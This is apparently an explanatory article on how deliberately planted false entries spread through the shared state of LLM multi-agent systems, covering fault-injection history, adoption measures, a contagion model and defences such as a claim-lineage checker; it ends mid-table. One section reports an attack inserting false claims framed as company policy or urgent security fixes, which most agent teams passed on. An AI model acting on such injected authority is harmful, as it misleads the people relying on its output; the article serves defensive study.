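# How planted errors spread and persist in the shared state of multi-agent systems

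## What is planted, and what is counted

A multi-agent system divides a job among several AI agents. Each agent is a large language model (LLM) that works under its own instructions and can usually call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The agents coordinate mostly in ordinary language, and in many systems they also read and write common records, such as a task board, a memory or a project folder. These records are called *shared state*, a term that covers anything that more than one agent can read and that later work can depend on.

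A false entry in shared state can mislead every agent that reads it. To measure this effect, researchers deliberately insert a false entry or value, called a *planted error*. They then count the agents, steps and outputs it reaches and measure how long it lasts. Because they know what is false and when it went in, they can trace it through the logs, which is much harder with an agent's own unnoticed mistake. Most of these experiments date from 2026, but the method and some of its vocabulary come from hardware testing.

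### Forms of shared state

The oldest form of shared state in AI is the blackboard. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s, consisted of independent modules that posted hypotheses about an utterance to a common data structure, where other modules examined and revised them. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, presented the design as a general way to make independent processes cooperate, and developers of LLM agents have recently returned to it. In LbMAS, the system in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents keep no private memory and communicate only through the blackboard. One agent looks for contradictions among the entries. If a designated decider has not settled the answer by the time the cycle stops, all the agents answer from whatever is then on the board. Every agent sees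 a false entry that stays on the board, and the agent checking for contradictions can detect it only if another entry disagrees with it.

Other forms differ in what they hold and how agents reach it:

- A memory store keeps facts, preferences and summaries from earlier work, often across sessions. An agent typically reads only the entries that a search returns for the task at hand.
- A plan, or task ledger, lists the steps of the job, their order and who has taken on what.
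- A registry is a lookup list: which tools exist, which agent handles which kind of request, which settings apply.
- A shared workspace is a folder of documents, tables and code that several agents edit.
- An intermediate file holds the output of one step and serves as input for the next. It may have a single intended reader, but whatever that reader gets wrong moves on with its own output.

The boundaries between types of shared state are loose. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of how LLM agents communicate, classifies the message repository of MetaGPT, a system of software-writing agents, as a blackboard, but it could also be called a workspace because the agents post code there. The label matters less for a planted error than who reads the record and when.

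### One write, many reads

A wrong date in a private message misleads one recipient, but the same date written once on a board that five agents read at the start of each of ten rounds is read fifty times. Web engineers know this effect from caches, which store recent answers to avoid repeating work. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a failure at Netflix in which a service returned a momentary error, the cache stored it by mistake, and other clients making the same request then received the stored error.

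Agents write as well as read, which gives errors a second way to spread. *Write-back* occurs when an agent takes content from shared state and stores it where others can read it again. For example, the agent might copy the date into a summary or build a schedule on it. Each later record that restates the planted error or derives from it is a *descendant*, and correcting the original record does not change its descendants. Hearsay-II partly addressed this problem with explicit links on the blackboard, which represent the inferences its modules made from one hypothesis to another. Erman and Lesser describe these links in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*. A plain-text summary has no such links unless its designers add them.

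The problem gets worse when state outlives the task. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions. They point out that an old summary can override fresh evidence because it is retrieved more strongly, and that a deleted record can survive in something derived from it. They also find that the literature focuses more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how to govern or recover it.

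### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when one can justifiably trust a computing system, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

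Suppose a shared task board gives the date of a furniture delivery as 21 May when the right date is 14 May. The typing slip (or the experimenter's edit) is the fault, the wrong date on the board is the error, and the failure occurs when a customer waits at home on the wrong day. The term *fault lifetime*, for the time from planting until the error no longer affects the system, is a little loose because it strictly refers to the lifetime of the error.

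Whether something is called a fault, an error or a failure also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Avižienis and colleagues describe an error that travels inside component A until it reaches the point where A serves component B. A has then failed, and its failure is an external fault for B. So if a staffing agent wrongly books the crew for 21 May, that agent has failed, but for the system as a whole the booking is another internal error that may never reach a customer.

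Many errors never cause a failure, for reasons given in the same taxonomy. The system may have redundancy, such as a second source for the date, which protects it even if nobody added it for that purpose. It may also be that no later step needs the wrong part of the state, or that something overwrites it before it is used. An error that is present but undetected is called a latent error, and a system that carries one can work correctly for some time before it fails.

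### A short history of fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to observe its effects. In the 1970s engineers did this by shorting connections on circuit boards. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, a 1997 survey by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, covers later methods, including probes that forced current onto a chip's pins and heavy-ion radiation that flipped bits inside it. One tool it describes, FIST, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, already had the structure that agent experiments use now. FIST placed a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, with one processor directly under the radiation source. The other processor served as a reference, and comparing the two showed whether the radiation had flipped any bits. Software tools achieved similar effects by overwriting registers and memory. They needed no expensive equipment, but the added code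 could disturb the program under test.

Hsueh and colleagues also noted that injecting faults into an operational system deals only with emulated faults and cannot provide figures such as the mean time between failures. Injection shows what happens once a fault is present, but not how often faults will occur, and the same is true of planting false entries on a task board.

Netflix later took the practice into live service. Its Chaos Monkey program terminates randomly selected virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In the general method described by Basiri and colleagues, engineers choose a measurable sign of normal operation (for Netflix, the number of video streams that users start per second), divide users into a control group and an experimental group, disturb the service only for the experimental group, and look for a difference. The term *blast radius*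 comes from this tradition. *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) uses it to describe how serious the effects of the experiment itself are, and engineers try to keep it small. In work on agents, it has become the quantity that researchers measure, and it means how many agents, steps, records or outputs the planted error affects.

Traditional software faults typically cause a crash, an exception or a timeout, but an agent that receives a wrong fact usually carries on. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an injector designed with this in mind, which introduces 15 types of fault by editing prompts, rewriting an agent's output before anyone receives it, or rerouting messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intercepts messages between agents and drops, delays or corrupts them. Both resemble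 the planted-error experiments, except that a corrupted message passes only once. A false record stays in place for agents that read it later, which affects how long the error lasts. MAS-FIRE's memory faults delete parts of an agent's conversation history but insert nothing false.

### The steps of an experiment

Designs vary, and not every study carries out all of the following steps. A complete experiment has six.

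1. The researchers choose a record and a false value for it. The value has to be plausible, or agents will reject it on sight, and distinctive enough that it would hardly turn up by itself. The researchers also decide whether the correct value remains available elsewhere. Without a second source, an agent can at best suspect that something is off.

2. They plant it. The *injection point* is the place and time at which the planted error enters the system: the task board before the first round, for instance, or the plan after step three. Then they check that it arrived. Zhou and colleagues mark a fault as not applied if the run ends before the message they meant to disturb, and leave it out of the analysis of effects. Counting such runs would make a system look sturdier than it is.

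3. They run the same task without it. A *paired run* consists of two runs of one task under the same settings, one clean and one with the planted error. The clean twin does the job of FIST's reference processor, though less exactly, because an LLM can respond differently to the same input and two clean runs may already diverge. One pair therefore proves little, and the researchers need many. The apparatus can have effects too. For this reason Zhou and colleagues send the messages of clean runs through the same interceptor, which passes them on unchanged.

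4. They log every read and every write, with the time and the agent. A log of writes alone cannot separate an agent that saw the false entry and rejected it from one that never opened the record.

5. They judge which agents took the false content over. A text search for the false date misses paraphrases ("a week later than planned") and flags agents that quote the date only to dispute it. Someone has to read the outputs, either a person or a second LLM, and that judge will make some mistakes as well. A planted value with a checkable consequence, such as a booking on a particular day, makes this easier.

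6. They decide when the error has ended. A corrected record does not settle the matter while descendants remain in use, and a quiet round or two proves little about a record that some agent may retrieve later. If the run stops while the error still has effects, the researchers know only a minimum for its lifetime, and statisticians call such a value *right-censored*.

### Exposure, adoption and damage

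The fifth step depends on the distinction between exposure and adoption. *Exposure* means that an agent has the false content in what it reads, whether or not it uses it. *Adoption* means that the agent asserts the false content or relies on it in an output or action. Damage to the final answer is separate from both. The furniture delivery example, with five invented agents and 21 May planted on the board in place of 14 May, shows how much the three can differ.

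| Agent | What it reads | What it does | Exposed | Adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costing | The board, for the weight of the load | Calculates the price and makes no use of the date | Yes | No |
| Routing | The board and the carrier's confirmation | Finds the conflict and plans the route for 14 May | Yes | No |
| Staffing | The board | Books a crew for 21 May and posts the booking | Yes | Yes |
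| Customer notices | The booking | Drafts an email that announces 21 May | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting | The price and the route plan | Submits both as the final answer | No | No |

Four of the five agents are exposed to the error and two adopt it, but the final answer is correct. One could defend any of these three measures as the blast radius, so a figure for blast radius means little without its unit. The customer-notices agent never opened the false record. It got the date from the booking, which the staffing agent had derived from that record and written back. If the routing agent now restores 14 May on the board, the booking and the email will still have the wrong date.

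### What the final answer hides

A benchmark that grades only the price and the route would give this run full marks. It would give the same marks to a run in which every agent checked the date with the carrier, and to one in which no agent read the board. Jia and colleagues criticize evaluation by task success because the score cannot distinguish a robust system from one that had a lucky retry. The score also doesn't show whether the error spread or whether the agents recovered from it, since a run in which an agent caught the error and repaired its consequences scores the same as one with nothing to repair.

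Zhou and colleagues examined 15,882 faults that reached their target messages, across three model configurations, and counted 1,457 runs that succeeded even though the trace showed that the fault had affected later steps. Of 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate failure signal, and the share was 76.2% when a message had arrived with part of its content missing. These were communication faults, so the percentages do not transfer to false entries in shared state. But the partial messages are the closest thing in their data to a planted error, because the receiving agent gets something that still looks valid.

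Netflix's engineers judge an experiment by what users experience, measured in streams started per second. They also watch internal measures such as processor load and response times, because a service can degrade before any user notices. For agents, the logs of reads, writes and adoptions serve as the internal measures.

A wrong final answer can also mislead if there is no matching clean run to compare it with, because agents fail at many tasks without a planted error. If 20 of 100 clean runs and 30 of 100 planted runs end in a wrong answer, the planted error accounts for about 10 of the 30 failures, and with samples of that size, even that difference could be partly due to chance.

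## An outdated notice spreading through six agent frameworks

The share of agents that have adopted the false content at each step measures the spread of an error more directly than the final answer does. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked this share in six frameworks, which are software libraries for assembling LLM agents into teams. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about the migration of a data source at the start of the first agent's system prompt, or standing instructions, then let the team work on its task. The notice entered shared state only when that agent wrote it into a message or document, where later agents could read and repeat it.

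The frameworks differ in which agents read what, and Xie and colleagues sort them into chains, stars and meshes. Final adoption is the average share of agents that had adopted the notice by the end.

| Framework | Type | Who reads what | Agents | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | Each role reads the output of the roles before it | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | Later roles read the requirements, design and code from earlier stages | 4 | 100% |
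| CrewAI | Star | Workers deal mainly with a manager, who collects their results | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | A supervisor activates one worker at a time and updates the shared state | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | Everyone reads one group chat | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | Everyone reads one running dialogue | 3 | 100% |

In five of the six teams, every agent was counted as an adopter by the end of every run. LangChain's runs varied, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points, so some stopped well short of full adoption. In the chains, the share of adopters rose in steps as each role took its turn. In LangGraph, it was already high by the second step, after the supervisor had passed the notice on, and the meshes reached full adoption before the third. Only two agents besides the seeded one have to speak in a team of three, so this speed is less alarming than it seems. It is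 more troubling that teams with a reviewer or a quality-assurance role also reached full adoption.

Xie and colleagues do not name the language model the agents used, so nobody can tell from these figures whether a stronger model would have flagged the notice as possibly wrong.

### What counted as adoption

Xie and colleagues count a claim as adopted if an agent either asserts it or relies on it. An agent relies on a claim if its conclusion or action would no longer hold were the claim removed or negated in what the agent had read. This test is meant to catch an agent that loads its data from the wrong address without ever mentioning the migration.

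The probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t is sᵢ(t), and S(t) is the average of sᵢ(t) over all agents. Xie and colleagues estimate both from how often agents adopt the claim over many runs. An S of 0.5 in a team of four can therefore mean that two agents adopted the claim in every run, or that all four did in half of the runs. They call it a false consensus when S stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

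A program counted adopters by searching the outputs for the planted text and discarding mentions in which the agent rejected or denied it. The count therefore included agents that copied the notice without comment, even if nothing in their work depended on it, although the definition of adoption excludes mere repetition.

### Belief or obedience

Placing the notice in a system prompt makes this problem worse. Operators use system prompts to tell agents what to do, so an agent that passes on a migration notice from there is doing its job. The agents downstream then receive the notice from the agent that sets the requirements, or from the manager. If they act on it, the code will load the wrong data whether they believed the notice or merely complied, but the distinction affects what one can conclude about other systems. Developers train models to follow system prompts, so compliance with one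 is weak evidence about how an agent would treat a doubtful line in a shared memory.

A second experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how much authority contributes. Xie and colleagues played an outside attacker who could insert a single message containing a false claim but could not change the system prompts. The tasks were data analysis, mathematics problems and science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and style of message. When the message stated the claim plainly, the claim reached the final product in at most 11.7% of runs for every framework and task type except MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7%. When the message framed the claim as a cooperative instruction in line with company policy, it reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. Framing it as an urgent security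 fix worked about as well.

Only the claim's apparent authority changed. These percentages are not directly comparable with S(t), since agents may have adopted a plainly stated claim halfway through and dropped it before the end. Still, they suggest that the full adoption of the migration notice is weak evidence that agents pass on whatever they read.

### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues also describe the spread mathematically, with two parameters. The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in the round after reading it in one neighbour's output. An agent's neighbours are the agents whose output it reads. The decay δ is the chance per round that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

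Neighbour j holds the claim with probability sⱼ(t), so it causes adoption with probability β·sⱼ(t) and fails to with probability 1 − β·sⱼ(t). If the neighbours act independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t)).

The update rule combines the adopters who keep the claim with the agents who newly take it over:

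sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·fᵢ(t).

This hypothetical example has six agents that all read one another and uses the values the study fitted to a mesh, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. One agent starts with the false claim, so S starts at 1/6, or about 0.17.

In the first round, the seeded agent keeps the claim with probability 0.975. Each of the other five has one neighbour that holds the claim and adopts it with probability 0.37. The average across the six agents is (0.975 + 5 × 0.37)/6, or about 0.47.

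In the second round, each of those five agents reads the seeded agent, which holds the claim with probability 0.975, and the four others, which each hold it with probability 0.37. The chance that none of them passes the claim on is (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)⁴, or about 0.35, so an agent without the claim adopts it with probability of about 0.65. Each of the five therefore now holds the claim with probability 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.65, or about 0.77. The seeded agent's probability is 0.96, since it may drop the claim and pick it up again from the others. S is now about 0.80.

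### The amplification condition

Whether a small error grows at first depends on how the network multiplies it. While all the probabilities are small, fᵢ is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' values, and 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. Let A be the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j, and a 0 otherwise. Each round then approximately multiplies the list of probabilities by (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the identity matrix (multiplying by I alone leaves the list unchanged).

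Multiplying the list by A replaces each agent's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. In a network with loops, repeating this makes the list grow in the long run by a fixed factor per round. That factor is the spectral radius ρ(A), formally the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. It is n − 1 when n agents all read one another, and the square root of m for a hub that exchanges messages with m workers. The whole expression grows by (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round, which exceeds 1 exactly when

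βρ(A) > δ.

For the error to spread, transmission along the links has to outpace decay. Xie and colleagues offer the ratio of transmission to decay as a risk indicator, which plays the same role as the reproduction number in epidemiology.

In the group of six, ρ(A) is 5, so the growth factor is 0.975 + 0.37 × 5 = 2.825. Multiplying 1/6 by this factor gives 0.47, the same result as the full rule. Multiplying again gives 1.33, which is impossible because the share of agents that have adopted the claim can't exceed 1. The early phase that the condition describes therefore lasts only one round in a group this small.

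### Fitted to a codeword

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the spread of a random, meaningless codeword, not the migration notice. They planted the codeword in groups of five agents, ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement, and counted an agent as infected when its output contained the exact string. A codeword was a sensible choice because it is easy to detect and does not depend on what a model knows. The fitted curves match the data closely, with mean squared errors between 0.0008 and 0.0045, but each fit adjusts two parameters to four data points.

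δ is supposed to include self-correction and verification, but a codeword cannot be false, so no agent has a reason to correct it. The counting rule also lowered δ. Once all five agents had produced the codeword, the researchers recorded full infection for every remaining round, so the data could not show a later decline. The fitted values of δ lie between 0 and 0.025, and with decay that low, almost any mesh or star satisfies the amplification condition. A mesh of five would fall below the threshold only if β were under 0.7%.

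β itself is meant to describe a single link, with the shape of the network left to A. The fitted values don't keep the two apart. β is 0.37 in the mesh, 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the one-way chain, for the same kind of codeword. One possible explanation is that four neighbours who repeat the same string are not four independent chances. With β = 0.37, an agent with four infected neighbours takes the codeword over with probability 0.84, not far from what a single neighbour achieves in the chain. Whatever the cause, a β measured in one arrangement is not a safe guide to another, and this applies to the group of six above as well.

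The chain also shows that a low ρ(A) does not make a system safe. A one-way chain has no loops, so whatever enters at the top leaves at the bottom after a few steps. This makes ρ(A) exactly 0, and the condition fails for any positive δ, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The spectral radius describes what happens to an error that keeps circulating, but an error can contaminate every stage of a pipeline in a single pass.

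*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Its chain has a spectral radius of 1, so its matrix must differ from the one used here. The chain again ranked as the most stable arrangement by spectral radius, but over 100 trials it built up roughly twice as much error as the mesh or the star. The paper's explanation is that each agent in the chain adds its own random deviations, which the spectral radius leaves out. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

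### Seeding the hub and seeding a worker

In the two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, Xie and colleagues planted the error with either the central agent (the hub) or one of the workers (a leaf). The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when the error started at the hub. When it started at a worker, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues call the ratio of the hub rate to the worker rate the impact factor, which is 6.29 for CrewAI and 10.31 for LangGraph.

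The model does predict that a hub matters more than a worker. An error's early growth follows a fixed pattern across the agents (the leading eigenvector of A), and a seed at the hub contributes more to that pattern. With three workers, however, the hub's weight is only about 1.7 times a worker's. The fitted star values, β = 0.67 and δ = 0, do even worse. With them, the update rule predicts that an error starting with one of three workers reaches about 88% of the team after three rounds, because the hub soon adopts it and passes it to everyone.

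The figures are low probably because the manager or supervisor did not pass on most of what it received. This apparent filtering is arguably the experiment's most useful finding, but a model with one β for all links cannot represent it.

In a team of four, the seeded worker alone makes up 25%, but both figures are lower than that. Either the percentage does not count agents, or in many runs even the seeded worker never produced the error. LangGraph's supervisor decides which worker acts next, and a worker that never gets a turn cannot spread anything. Zhou and colleagues excluded runs in which the planted fault never arrived. If the leaf figures include such runs, they understate how far an error travels from a worker that does get a turn, and the impact factor is too high.

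### One question or many

Under the update rule, an agent that has resisted the claim can still adopt it in any later round. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested a protocol in which each agent answers only once, when a false report first reaches it. They used six instances of grok-4.3, an xAI model, on invented tasks with two possible answers, and gave one instance a false answer to spread. Each of the others saw the false report, rated at 0.80 reliability, and a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90.

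When all six agents could read one another, an average of 1.67 of the five exposed agents adopted the false answer. Including the seeded agent, that is 44% of the group, close to the 47% after one round in the worked example. The spread among the six agents stopped there because all of them had answered, whereas the update rule in the worked example continues to 80%.

Asking again would probably have changed little, because the model's answers depended on the stated reliabilities and not on chance. In all 420 decisions, it accepted the false report when its private source had the lower rating, answered that it was unsure when the ratings were equal, and otherwise kept the correct answer. Niu and colleagues call this a controlled instruction-following test. Like the migration notice, it measures only how agents act on a rule about whom to trust.

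In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change in its input, instead of using a single β. An LLM compares paired runs and scores how much each agent's inputs and outputs differ, separately for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. They derive the estimates from these scores and combine them along the workflow. They treat every call to an agent as a separate point, so a feedback loop becomes a finite sequence and the calculation needs no long-run threshold. This method suits a pipeline much better than ρ(A) does.

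They also tested the predictions on tasks not used for fitting. Across experimental conditions, the predicted and measured susceptibility to planted errors had a rank correlation of 0.84 on average (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The agents ran on three Qwen models, the smallest with 9 billion parameters. The method has to be fitted to each workflow, and it predicts how much the content changes, not how many agents adopt a particular claim.

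### Polluted rounds and late correction

Xie and colleagues also argue that an error becomes harder to correct the longer it stays in the project, because later work builds on it and a correction then contradicts a set of mutually consistent documents. They call this consensus inertia and measure it in accumulated polluted rounds, the amount of erroneous context the team has produced before someone intervenes.

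| Intervention at step | Agent addressed | Accumulated polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

The argument is plausible, but these numbers are not evidence for it. The count stops at the intervention, so it doesn't measure the correction's effect. It is also almost bound to be higher when the intervention comes later, because the error has had more rounds to spread. The table would look the same if every agent had accepted the correction immediately, whether it came at step 2 or step 6. The figures do give an idea of how much material someone would have to check.

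Testing the claim would require issuing the same correction to the same agent at different steps, then counting how many agents still relied on the notice some rounds later. In the published comparison, the agent receiving the correction also changes, from the architect to the quality-assurance engineer and back.

### The lineage graph

The defence that Xie and colleagues propose sits between the agents without changing how they are connected. It intercepts each message and uses GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, to split the message into single claims. A record called the lineage graph stores each claim with its source, its time, whether it is confirmed, and its links to the claims it supports or contradicts.

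A small language-inference model compares each new claim with the confirmed ones. A claim that follows from them goes through, and a claim that contradicts them goes back to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message. All other claims are treated as uncertain. The lightest mode, Speed, lets uncertain claims through with a warning label. Balanced mode checks those from influential agents, such as agents that summarize or decide, and Strict mode checks all of them. Both modes check claims against a knowledge base that the researchers built, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

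They tested this in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph and compared it with a simpler method in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. Their reported averages include the plainly stated claims, which rarely needed stopping. The third column averages their results for only the claims with borrowed authority.

| Method | Final product clean, all claims | Clean, claims with borrowed authority | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
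|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 6% | 100.6 | 13,212 |
| Speed | 89% | 86% | 149.9 | 20,789 |
| Balanced | 93% | 90% | 178.5 | 30,947 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 214.6 | 56,314 |

Self-review does almost nothing to stop a claim that looks official. In LangGraph, plainly stated claims even did more damage in the runs with self-review, contaminating 47.5% of final products on the data-analysis tasks, compared with 8.3% in the earlier runs without it. The lineage graph works far better, but Strict mode takes roughly five times as long and uses more than seven times as many tokens as teams with no defence, which needed 41.2 seconds and 7,365 tokens per task in a separate test.

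The gains are also uneven. MetaGPT and AutoGen stayed clean in most combinations. In LangGraph, when the false claim was presented as a security fix on the science questions, Strict mode kept only 45% of the final products clean, while the cheaper Speed mode kept 82.5% clean. Each mode had 40 runs on this combination, so the gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the Strict defence one at a time. When it still checked every claim but could not block messages, it kept 3.1% of final products clean, hardly more than the 2.2% with no defence. It kept 14.4% clean without the screening and checking steps, and 40% when the system handled whole messages instead of single claims.

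Blocking can also halt the work. AGrail, an existing tool that replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder, kept 75% to 83% of the final products clean, depending on the type of task, but at most 21% of its runs counted as safely completed, compared with 88% to 99% in Strict mode.

All of this relies on the list of confirmed claims, which is itself shared state. On a set of claims labelled by people, 20% of those the language-inference model accepted as following from the evidence did not follow from it. If a false claim entered the confirmed list, the system would accept restatements of it and send true claims that contradict it back to the agents that wrote them, marked as errors. The attacks in this study all entered through messages, and none started from a false entry on the list.

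## Corrupted tables and documents in a shared workspace

A column of figures under the wrong heading can mislead agents just as much as a false sentence, but it leaves no fixed wording to search for afterwards. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted errors of this sort in a workspace that several agents shared. They compared the sequence of actions in paired runs and checked whether the final answer had changed, rather than counting the agents that adopted an error.

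### The workspace and the corruption

The tasks were 32 questions with attached files, taken from GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants. Four separate agents handled tables, documents, images and audio. A computation agent ran calculations, a fact checker compared claims with the evidence in the files, and a synthesizer wrote the final answer. The agents communicated only through the workspace. Each one read it, did its part and wrote the result back as a typed entry, such as an extracted table or a computed value. A router, also an LLM, then read the workspace and picked the next agent.

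The researchers mostly corrupted the content that the system had extracted from the files, rather than the files themselves, because parsing errors are more common than damaged source files. They list 21 kinds of corruption.

| File type | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Tables | Swapped columns, wrong labels, symbols in number cells, duplicated rows, irrelevant columns, changed units |
| Documents | Misread characters, changed numbers, redacted text, shuffled paragraphs, encoding errors, removed sections |
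| Images | Blur, noise, low resolution, partial occlusion, reduced contrast, watermark |
| Audio | Background noise, changed speed, loss of high frequencies |

Only some of these corruptions are planted errors in the sense used so far. A changed number is a false value, but a removed section or a blurred image mostly takes information away. The overall results combine all the types, so they don't show how agents deal with false values alone. The paper also doesn't report whether an agent that extracted a file a second time got clean content or the corrupted version again. If the content was clean, a retry would have repaired the damage.

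Both runs of a pair used the same roles, prompts, tools, retry rules and random seeds. The temperature was 0, which is meant to make a model choose its most probable next word every time. The researchers analysed 614 pairs, run on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B.

### From an event log to a distance

The comparison starts from a log of events, including routing decisions, tool calls, writes to the workspace, agents' outputs and the final answer. Two runs rarely match word for word, so Mazhar and colleagues reduce each event to a *structural signature*, which records the kind of action and drops most of the content. For a routing decision, the signature records the chosen agent. For a tool call, it records the tool, the operation and whether the call succeeded, but not what the tool returned.

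Each run thus becomes a list of signatures, S for the clean run and S′ for the corrupted one. The edit distance ED(S, S′) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer list gives the normalized structural edit distance:

d = ED(S, S′) / max(|S|, |S′|).

It is 0 when both runs took the same actions in the same order, and 1 when nothing matches.

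In an invented example, a table in the workspace lists loads of 12,000, 9,000 and 15,000 kg at three depots, and the question is how many 10-tonne lorries are needed to carry them. The loads total 36 tonnes, so the answer is four. In the corrupted run, stray symbols in the weights make the table tool fail. The router then calls the computation agent, which strips the symbols with a short Python program.

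| Clean run | Run with stray symbols | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Router picks data analyst | Router picks data analyst | None |
| Table tool succeeds | Table tool fails | Substitution |
| | Router picks computation agent | Insertion |
| | Python tool succeeds | Insertion |
| Agent writes the total | Agent writes the total | None |
| Router picks synthesizer | Router picks synthesizer | None |
| Synthesizer gives the answer | Synthesizer gives the answer | None |

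One substitution and two insertions make an edit distance of 3. The longer list has seven events, so d = 3/7, or about 0.43, though the answer is still four lorries.

The *first divergence point* is the earliest event in this alignment at which the signatures differ, which here is the second event. It marks where the error first changed what the agents did, which may be long after one of them first read the error. Mazhar and colleagues express this point as a fraction of the run's length to compare short and long runs, and they also record the kind of difference.

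### A wrong number on an unchanged path

Now suppose the corruption converts the weights to pounds but leaves the heading as "kg". The loads seem to add up to about 79,400 kg, and the synthesizer's answer is eight lorries. The table tool still succeeds, the data analyst still writes a total, and the router still picks the synthesizer. All five signatures match those of the clean run, so the distance is 0 and there is no first divergence point, even though the table, the total and the answer are wrong.

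The same would happen with any other wrong number. The signature of a tool result or workspace entry does not include the value, so a false value affects the distance only if an agent or tool acts differently because of it.

The log also has a dependency graph, which could help with this. Every tool result, workspace entry and message records which earlier items it drew on, so following these links forward from the corrupted table finds everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the run with pounds, these are the total and the final answer. But the graph would mark the same two records in the run with stray symbols, where both are correct, because it only shows which records the error could have reached. Finding out which ones it did reach requires comparing their values with the clean run.

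Mazhar and colleagues built the graph but do not report the blast radius, meaning the number of records descended from the false value. They also did not measure whether each agent that read the false value adopted it, which researchers could do by checking those agents' answers.

Comparing content can reveal changes that a comparison of actions misses. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) paired runs of single agents on original and altered questions and compared the text of their reasoning. Rewording a question usually left the agent's first action unchanged. From the second step on, however, it made the agent's reasoning 5.6 to 10.5 points less similar to the original run than changing only the layout or order, or adding an irrelevant sentence, did. None of these edits changed the correct answer, so the experiment measured drift rather than the spread of an error.

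### The noise floor

To measure how far two clean runs differ, Mazhar and colleagues ran 20 of the tasks five times each without corruption and compared each task's runs in pairs. The mean distance was 0.05 and the median was 0, so at least half of the pairs followed identical paths. The interquartile range was 0.117. Distances can't be negative, so the lower quartile was also 0, and about a quarter of the pairs must have differed by 0.117 or more.

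This variation is the *noise floor*. The 0.43 in the example is well above it, but a distance of 0.1 in a single pair could easily be chance. The paper gives no cut-off for counting a run as diverged. If any distance above 0 was enough, at least a quarter of the clean pairs would count as diverged too.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) explain in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that identical runs can differ even at temperature 0, because of rounding in parallel computations and the way a server groups requests. They ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. At temperature 0, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences grew into different approaches to the task.

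The noise floor also depends on the model and its settings. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, applied the same kind of edit distance to the names of the tools that single agents called in ten identical runs per task at temperature 1.0. The average distance was 0.13 across six models and 0.29 for Llama 3.3 70B. These runs often had only two or three tool calls, so a single difference could change the distance a lot, but the variation between models still means that researchers have to measure the floor for each new setup.

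A measure that includes content would show more variation between runs to begin with. In Yagubyan's runs, the order in which agents called tools had a similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for the arguments they passed. Most of that extra variation seems harmless, because argument consistency had no detectable relation to whether the agents completed the task. A content-based comparison therefore has to distinguish a wrong number from a reworded search query. This is easier with a planted error, because the researchers know which value to look for.

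Answers also vary between identical runs, but Mazhar and colleagues report only how paths varied across repeated clean runs. Some of the answers that changed in their corrupted runs would probably have changed without corruption.

### Four outcomes

In their conference slides, Mazhar and colleagues arrange the results in a grid by whether each corrupted run followed the same path as the clean run and whether it gave the same answer.

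| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
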